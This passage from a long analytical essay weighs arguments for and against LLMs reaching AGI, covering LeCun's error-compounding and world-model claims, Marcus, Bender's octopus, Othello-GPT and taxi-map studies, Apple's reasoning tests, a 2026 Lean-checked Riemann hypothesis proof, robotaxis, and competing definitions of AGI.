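LeCun's argument begins with how an LLM writes. It produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is

P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being acceptable, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.005 percent. LeCun presented this calculation in talks from 2023 onwards and concluded that developers couldn't fix the problem without a major redesign.

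The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions often fail. Many tokens in an answer don't affect whether it is correct, and a model can notice a mistake and go back. Reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens before answering hard questions, and usually get more accurate as they write more. The formula fits better when an agent does a long task and can't check its steps. Toby Ord's half-life for agents uses the same formula, with minutes in place of tokens.

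LeCun then argues that text contains too little about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which comes to some 115 terabytes. That is roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest LLMs, and it covers things people rarely write down, such as how a dropped cloth folds. But people born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence. This shows that the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a mind needs, though it doesn't show that text would be enough, since blind people can touch and move things.

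The last step concerns planning. LeCun wants a system with a world model that predicts the next state from the present state and a possible action. The system can then simulate many sequences of actions, compare the predicted results with its goal, and carry out the best sequence. A plain LLM does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question is. Reasoning models can partly avoid this limit by generating more tokens for harder problems and rejecting bad plans. LeCun considers this an inefficient way to search, because people and animals can think through a physical action without using words.

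### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The obvious way to learn a world model is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video, but most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. In a video of a car approaching a junction, nobody could predict how every leaf on the trees behind it will move, and a network penalised for each wrong pixel wastes capacity on the leaves.

In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to avoid this. One network, called an encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, its representation. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network predicts the second representation from the first, and training reduces the prediction error. The encoders can therefore leave out the leaves and keep the position and speed of the car. But if both encoders output the same numbers whatever the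 video shows, the prediction is perfect even though the representations contain no information about the video. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, tested the idea on robots in June 2025. It trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm to predict the effects of the arm's movements. Researchers used the model to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, giving it pictures of the desired result. At each step, the system compared possible movements in its world model and made the one whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture. It moved a cup to the right place in 80 percent of attempts and a box in 65 percent, and took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. This shows that a JEPA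 model can plan, although a toddler can do the same tasks.

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a Paris-based company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and that commercial applications could take years. The funding reflects investors' confidence in LeCun, but evidence for JEPA has to come from experiments such as V-JEPA 2.

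### Marcus and the case for symbols

In 1998, Marcus reported training a small neural network to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110. The network had learned what to do with each digit separately, and its training had never required it to output a 1 in the last place. A one-line program that sets the output equal to the input doesn't have this problem because it uses a variable, which can stand for any number. Marcus concluded that neural networks generalise well within the kinds of examples they were trained on but badly beyond them.

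In his Royal Society lecture of October 2025, he said that he had seen the same weakness "over and over" since then. R&D World lists some of his examples, including models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and others that drew five hands when asked for three. He also objected to the idea that one mechanism, predicting sequences from large amounts of data, could do everything a mind does. He argued that the mind has parts that work in different ways, so AI should too. He favours "neurosymbolic" systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and explicit programs handle rules and logic. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of biological molecules.

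Examples of silly mistakes go out of date quickly, and a badly drawn hand is weak evidence of how well a language model reasons. Marcus's proposal to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning has lasted better. Current LLMs routinely write and run programs, which Marcus described in 2025 as a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. Defenders of LLMs reply that the network determines when to write a program and what to put in it, so the symbols are a tool, like a calculator. Who deserves the credit matters little to the claim that AGI is a technological trajectory, because if developers can supply symbolic reasoning by giving an LLM ordinary software, continued progress can close the gap Marcus identified.

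### Bender on form and meaning

In a 2020 paper, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between linguistic form and something outside language. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders, making convincing small talk. The other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to send, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

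Critics answer that text is connected to the world because the patterns among words partly match the patterns among things, as in Agüera y Arcas's example of the falling glass bottle. The argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone, and developers now train models on images paired with text and on the results of running programs. A modern chatbot would give sensible advice about the bear, though Bender could reply that people have written plenty of advice about bears and the octopus never had access to it.

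Even if Bender is right about meaning, it doesn't follow that LLMs will fail at any particular task. Most definitions of AGI depend on what a system can do, so her argument counts against AGI only if a lack of meaning eventually causes poor performance. Researchers have looked for such failures by examining what small networks learn and by giving large ones problems that differ slightly from familiar ones.

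### Do networks build world models?

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board. After training, about 0.01 percent of the model's predicted moves were illegal.

The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to work out the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a probe of a network that had not learned the game. They also altered Othello-GPT's internal activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its internal board to make predictions. This is good evidence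 against the claim that a model trained on sequences can learn only which symbols tend to follow which.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that a model can predict accurately without a coherent world model. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan, and almost every turn the models proposed was legal. A model with a map should give the same options after two routes that end at the same junction, but these models often gave different ones. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's answers, it contained impossible streets that passed over other streets. Closing 1 percent of the streets cut one model's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

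In 2025 Vafa and others trained a model on orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force acting on each planet, which should be easy for a model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its force predictions were poor, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. This suggests that the model could predict orbits without understanding what causes them.

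The two sets of results are compatible. Vafa's team also tested Othello models, and one trained on random legal games had a coherent model of the board. Similarly, taxi models trained on random routes learned better maps than those trained only on efficient ones. Networks seem to build a world model when the training data is varied enough that shortcuts fail. But these were all small networks trained on one kind of data, whereas a leading LLM can state Newton's law and write a program that applies it. It is harder to tell whether an LLM would identify, without prompting, a simple law behind an unfamiliar set of measurements, and that question matters more for AI that does science.

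### Reasoning or familiar patterns?

In October 2024 Apple researchers published GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems with changeable names and numbers. Changing these details lowered many models' scores but hardly affected GPT-4o's. A stronger test added an irrelevant fact. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Scores dropped by up to 65 percent, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points.

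Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* followed in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that researchers can make steadily harder, including the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models beat ordinary LLMs at medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain point. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method barely helped.

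Critics soon found problems with the test. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and writing them all out would exceed the models' output limits. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve. Models that couldn't list every move for a tall tower could often write a short program that did. But these objections don't undermine one of Apple's findings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so familiarity probably explains part of the difference.

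Later in 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant used a small OpenAI model to solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. The result answers LeCun's calculation, because voting can make the error rate per step as low as the user is willing to pay for. It only partly answers Apple's criticism, because people had already broken the problem into steps.

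Leading models have since gone far beyond school arithmetic, and GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. This makes it implausible that they cannot reason at all. Irrelevant details could still mislead them, because a system with uneven abilities can do research mathematics and still make elementary mistakes.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a count by *Quanta Magazine* of 377 results, most of them produced from a single prompt. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The difference is important. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic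 parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have had to retract several AI results without Lean proofs but none with them. (His title is a joke about a name for LLMs that Bender and others coined in 2021.)

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero. It limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple formula. For numbers up to a million, the formula gives about 78,630 primes, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, here 1,000.

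Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but did not publish a conventional paper. The next day, the proof was certified by the Lean community and the community that maintains Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their statement, which lists four checks.

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed |
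| Does the code compile? | dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it |

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the Mathlib statement more than a year earlier, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof. The last check matters because Lean itself has had bugs. In September the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated one that let Lean accept a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026),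 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

The proof is therefore very likely correct, but mathematicians don't yet understand it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version on 26 November. His explanation of the ideas ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

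It is less certain how much of the work Claude did. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says he combined two ideas that he had seen work in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in another branch of mathematics, but that proof uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out much of the replacement. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in those parts.

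Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. He notes that a brilliant mathematician guided it for months, and argues that an AGI wouldn't have needed him. Anthropic's report on an earlier attempt supports Marcus, since Claude was unable to resolve the hypothesis itself, though it found a lesser new result. But OpenAI's October results, most of which took one prompt, show that models can do some original mathematics without an expert guiding them. Marcus also complains that the proof is 250,000 pages long, a figure that Alpöge withdrew the next day, saying it had been a joke.

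The proof is a clear counterexample to LeCun's first step. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. Lean makes such a proof possible by rejecting wrong steps, so the model can try again. Marcus can fairly point out that Lean is a symbolic program of the kind he recommends, although Claude and Alpöge supplied the ideas that Lean checked.

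The proof barely affects Bender's argument, because in mathematics form is enough. The validity of a formal proof depends only on how its symbols follow from one another, so a checker doesn't need to know what a prime number is. If Bender is right that the system has no access to what she calls meaning, the proof shows how much a system can achieve without it. Some mathematicians have a related complaint about the result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* repeats a remark by Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University that mathematics asks "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all".

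The main question for AGI is whether this ability extends to other subjects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the ability might not generalise far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because software can't definitively test a wedding plan. It is now very hard to maintain that LLMs lack the understanding to do original work in fields where software can test the answer, but the evidence that they have it elsewhere is much weaker.

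### Driving, robots and the physical world

Elon Musk said the proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied in a post on 22 November that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", even though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice (quoted in NDTV, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

A level-5 car can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. Robotaxis are at level 4, which means they need no driver but work only in certain areas and conditions. LeCun is right that nobody has built a level-5 car, but this is an imperfect test of intelligence because a taxi company has little reason to serve every mountain track before it has covered the big cities.

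Robotaxis drive very well within the areas where they operate. By September 2025, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own estimate, they had about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads. LeCun's 17-year-old is not a high standard of safety, since American drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers.

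Teenage drivers handle surprises better than self-driving cars do. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. A person who has never seen a city-wide power cut can usually work out what to do, but many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and those requests had piled up.

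LeCun's comparison with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours leaves out the learning that came before. As one user pointed out, the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". This partly supports LeCun, who argues that those years give people a world model that makes driving quick to learn. The comparison is strong evidence that machines learn physical skills inefficiently, but it does little to show that they can't learn them.

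Household robots were further behind in 2025. That October, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried Neo, a humanoid home robot sold by the company 1X. A person controlled it remotely throughout, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, had more success with autonomous robots, which tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never seen, though not reliably. The company built their software on a model already trained on images and text. This weakens the strongest version of LeCun's argument, since what a model learns from images and text evidently helps a robot act.

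A robot can fail because of weak hands or slow motors as well as poor understanding. Meta's IntPhys 2 test, published in June 2025, avoids this problem with videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. People spotted the impossible events almost every time, while the leading models of the time mostly did no better than chance. An LLM that matched people on new videos of this kind would be better evidence against LeCun's view than any mathematical proof.

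## Whether AGI is one thing that can arrive

The argument's conclusion is that AGI is foreseeable. Astronomers can foresee an eclipse partly because everyone agrees on what counts as one, but people disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era, while Gary Marcus said that Astra fell short of AGI by conventional definitions. Some critics think the term doesn't refer to anything that could arrive.

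### Jaggedness

Jaggedness is very uneven ability, beyond experts on some tasks and below ordinary people on others. The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 typical consulting tasks, those with GPT-4 completed about 12 percent more, worked 25 percent faster and produced noticeably better answers. On another task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would mislead people, its users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally difficult can lie on opposite sides of it.

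People have uneven abilities too, but those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. An employer can therefore infer something about a candidate's judgement from their exam results. The same inference is much less reliable for an AI system.

This makes it hard to say how close a system is to AGI. Two systems might each outperform the typical person on 80 of 100 tasks. If the first narrowly fails the other 20 for unrelated reasons, ordinary improvements might fix all of those failures within two years. If the second fails because all 20 require learning from months of experience, which no current method provides, it could stay at 80 for decades.

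The 80 percent figure also depends on how someone divides work into tasks. If a critic splits each of the 20 failed tasks into four smaller ones, the system passes 80 of 160 tasks, or 50 percent, even though its abilities are the same.

The effect on jobs is just as uncertain. If every job consists of ten tasks and the 20 percent of tasks the system fails at are scattered at random, it can do about 11 percent of jobs completely (0.8^10). If the failures are concentrated in a fifth of jobs, it can do the other 80 percent.

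One response is to require a minimum level in every area instead of a high average. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers proposed such a standard in March 2026, under which an AGI must at least match the median person in each of ten areas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, prefers a looser version. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he predicted that AGI would "still be jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

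A minimum still depends on which people the system is compared with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that company definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a random person or an average. Few individuals would reach the median in all ten areas, so even the DeepMind standard is stricter than "as capable as a typical human" suggests.

### Is there a milestone?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Witnesses to the first test in 1945 could see at once that it had worked, and the bomb changed world politics within weeks.

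Narayanan and Kapoor think that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans, under either of two definitions. If AGI means a set of abilities, a system that acquires them will have little immediate effect, because businesses may need decades to reorganise their work around it. If AGI means a transformation of the economy, people will recognise it only afterwards, as they did the Industrial Revolution.

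Basil Halperin's argument about interest rates suggests a way to look for the economic kind of AGI before the transformation is complete. His rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra growth adds about one point to real rates (rates after inflation). Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that real rates had risen three to four points since 2021, but Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres, and Astra's release added little to it. He also cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. To him, this suggests that investors were disappointed.

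The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an AI that could replace AI researchers would not need to spread through the whole economy to have large effects, because a few companies could put it to work immediately. Aschenbrenner chose his definition of AGI for this reason. Whether such an AI would be a milestone depends on how much it could speed up progress, which is still uncertain. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasters could still predict when systems will have particular abilities, though the dates would matter less.

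### Is intelligence one quantity?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that AI advances along a single scale. Her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists fallacies behind overconfident predictions, beginning with the assumption that progress in narrow AI lies on a continuum with general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. In a 2024 essay in *Science*, she added that many AI researchers treat intelligence as a quantity that can grow without limit. Researchers who study people and animals more often describe a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suit a particular body and way of life. For example, whether a bat is more intelligent than a crow depends on which abilities we decide matter.

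Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had tried to define such a quantity in 2007. They proposed measuring how well an agent achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula multiplies each reward by a weight and adds up the results. Simpler environments get more weight, and adding ten bits to an environment's description reduces its weight to about a thousandth.

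The formula gives every agent a single score without mentioning human beings, but nobody can calculate the score exactly because no program can compute K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unusual choice of language could put almost any agent near the top or bottom of the scale. The formula therefore supports part of Mitchell's complaint, since researchers must decide how much each environment counts before they can get a single scale.

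Mitchell's objection is weaker when a single number is used only to compare AI models with one another. The best models on one benchmark usually do well on others, so an average like Epoch AI's index can summarise much of the difference between them. But the same average can still be a poor measure of how close models are to people, whose strengths are different.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes six traps that the goal creates. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word believe they are pursuing the same thing. In another, "generality debt", researchers promise general ability and put off deciding what their system is for and how to test it. The paper recommends more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider group of people.

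A broad goal can be useful. "Curing cancer" attracted money and talent for decades although cancer turned out to be hundreds of diseases, and researchers could still measure survival for each one. But nobody could sensibly say in what year scientists would cure cancer, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a similar worry about AGI. Their paper is about what researchers should aim for, however, so it doesn't show that systems matching people at most tasks will never exist.

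### Forecasting a vague threshold

A threshold can be vague and still foreseeable. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but his barber may correctly predict that he will be bald by 50. Disagreement about the exact threshold matters even less when growth is exponential. Suppose one person reserves "AGI" for systems that can complete month-long tasks and another for systems that can complete year-long ones. If the length of the tasks that systems can complete doubles every four months, they would reach the second threshold only about 14 months after the first, even though it is 12 times higher.

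Sarma and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They found that expected dates moved earlier under several definitions, so the choice of definition affects the size of the change but not its general direction. They also note that people with similar training, the same data and the same definition still disagree, so better definitions would not end the dispute.

The reply works for borderline cases on one scale, but not when two people use "AGI" for different abilities and only one of those abilities is improving. A barber can foresee baldness from a customer's gradual, visible hair loss, but he can't use it to predict when the customer will need glasses.

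Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to avoid a single threshold for AGI in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They graded systems by performance and separately classified them as narrow or general. General systems cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
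| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s language program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

Under this scheme, someone who said in 2023 that AGI had arrived and someone who denied it could both have been right, the first about Emerging AGI and the second about Competent AGI. A forecaster can also predict a date for each level. But a general system needs to perform at a given level on only "most" cognitive tasks to qualify for it, so a system could count as Expert and still be useless at a large minority of them. As Fletcher and Khan note, the framework doesn't settle which tasks should count. Google DeepMind's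 2026 proposal requires competence in all ten areas, but the tests are incomplete. Fortune reports that the researchers offered $200,000 in prizes for help with five areas where existing tests were weakest.

### A proof that AGI is out of reach?

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They presented a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI through machine learning in a practical amount of time. Their argument runs as follows:

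1. Represent human behaviour as pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person might do in it. Give an imaginary engineer as many accurate examples as she wants.
2. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks suitable behaviour in new situations slightly more often than guessing would.
3. Assume that she has a method that always does this in a practical amount of time.
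4. She could then use the method on another problem. Given some labelled examples, she must determine whether a short program predicts the labels perfectly or whether no reasonably short program beats guessing. She runs her method and checks its program on fresh examples. If it beats guessing, the first answer is right, and otherwise the second is.
5. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this second problem is NP-hard. A fast solution would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems for which most computer scientists believe none exist.
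6. Therefore her method can't exist.

"Practical" here means that the time needed doesn't explode as situations become more complex. If a situation is described by 300 yes-or-no facts, a method that checked every possibility would have to check about 2×10^90 of them, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster chips would not make this practical. Van Rooij and colleagues also make the engineer's task easier by assuming that she has perfect data and needs only to beat guessing.

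*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, identifies a gap in the argument. The method in step 3 has to work for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including the artificial ones that make Hirahara's problem hard. An engineer only needs a method that works for human behaviour, which is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard in general, but delivery companies find very good routes every day.

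Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns. They would also have to account for real learning systems finding some patterns more easily than others, and the easier patterns may be the ones that matter.

His criticism succeeds. The proof uses no fact about human beings, so if it were valid, the same steps would show that no program could learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The argument still shows that a practical search may not find a program that fits the data, even if one exists and the data is unlimited. Someone who says that scaling *must* eventually produce human-like intelligence therefore needs evidence about the problem itself. The success of LLMs is such evidence, although it covers some abilities much better than others. Most definitions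 of AGI also require a system to do tasks well, which it could do without behaving like a person.

### The first claims of arrival

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. They gave it problems they thought it was unlikely to have seen, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, or stacking a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. Bubeck and colleagues called it an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They used a definition of intelligence from a group of psychologists in 1994 that included learning from experience, and they acknowledged that GPT-4 could not do this in any lasting way.

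Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig dropped the qualification that October in an essay titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They pointed out that LLMs could discuss almost any topic, do many kinds of task, work in several languages, and learn from examples in a prompt. They compared the models with ENIAC, which was slow and unreliable but was still the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, so a machine that masters it can go on to many others. In January 2026, the writer Robin Sloan relied on generality alone when he declared that "generality has been achieved" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

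The claim that AGI arrived in 2023 is reasonable by its own definition, since generality is a real difference between an LLM and a chess engine. But that definition sets no minimum level of skill, so later failures hardly count against the claim. It also makes the trajectory claim trivial, because forecasters can't foresee something that has already happened.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego set a higher standard for general intelligence, sufficient breadth and depth of ability, and argued that current LLMs meet it. They thought critics were demanding things that no person has, such as perfection or expertise in every subject. People credit one another with general intelligence after a conversation or a few exam results, so the four thought it inconsistent to reject much stronger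 evidence from a machine.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high benchmark scores don't demonstrate flexibility in the real world. New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces three objections by Capraro to claims that AGI has arrived. He says these claims replace robustness, generalisation and reliability with benchmark performance, confuse this performance with the ability to handle novelty, and ignore how differently people and machines can reach the same answer.

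The point about reliability still has force, as OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks show. The point about novelty is weaker than it was in February, because models have since learned unfamiliar ARC games and solved open mathematical problems. The third point matters only if the definition of AGI covers how a system works as well as what it does, and Morris and colleagues deliberately left how it works out of theirs.

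### Astra and the AGI era

At Astra's launch, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI no longer had contractual consequences and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days earlier, Altman had said AGI was "at best" a "very poorly defined term" (Formosa Deportiva, *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, an article in the Swiss newspaper Blick, concluded that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

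It is unclear which definition of AGI Brockman meant. The Next Web (2026) reports that he used the one in OpenAI's charter, but gives that definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is not the charter's wording. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists scores of 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on automating workflows. These scores don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work, as the charter's definition would require.

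He was more specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He described a "real AI" as something that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, by whatever mechanism. He also predicted that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Surveys can test that prediction. In the Cybernews poll a month later, 22 percent of AI researchers said that AGI already existed. That is far from most, though his prediction also covered the model after Astra.

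In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, using a test that involved building a billion-dollar technology company. Roytburg attributes the test to Huang, but pontifexaaman, in *The Bridge to AGI*, says that Fridman proposed it and that Huang immediately added that many such products lose their users after a couple of months. The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the test would remain hypothetical until an AI, or one person with an AI, built a billion-dollar company. Huang later called the term "AGI" effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. On 6 September he posted that "AGI has arrived" and gave no definition.

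The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, including making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree and passing the entrance exams for ordinary jobs. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) concludes that no generally accepted test exists and that nobody has evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the Turing test, it relies on results from earlier GPT models. It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced that month, for example, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to check it. The warning is useful because AI systems may together be able to do everything on a list even when no single system can.

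### What would count against a denial?

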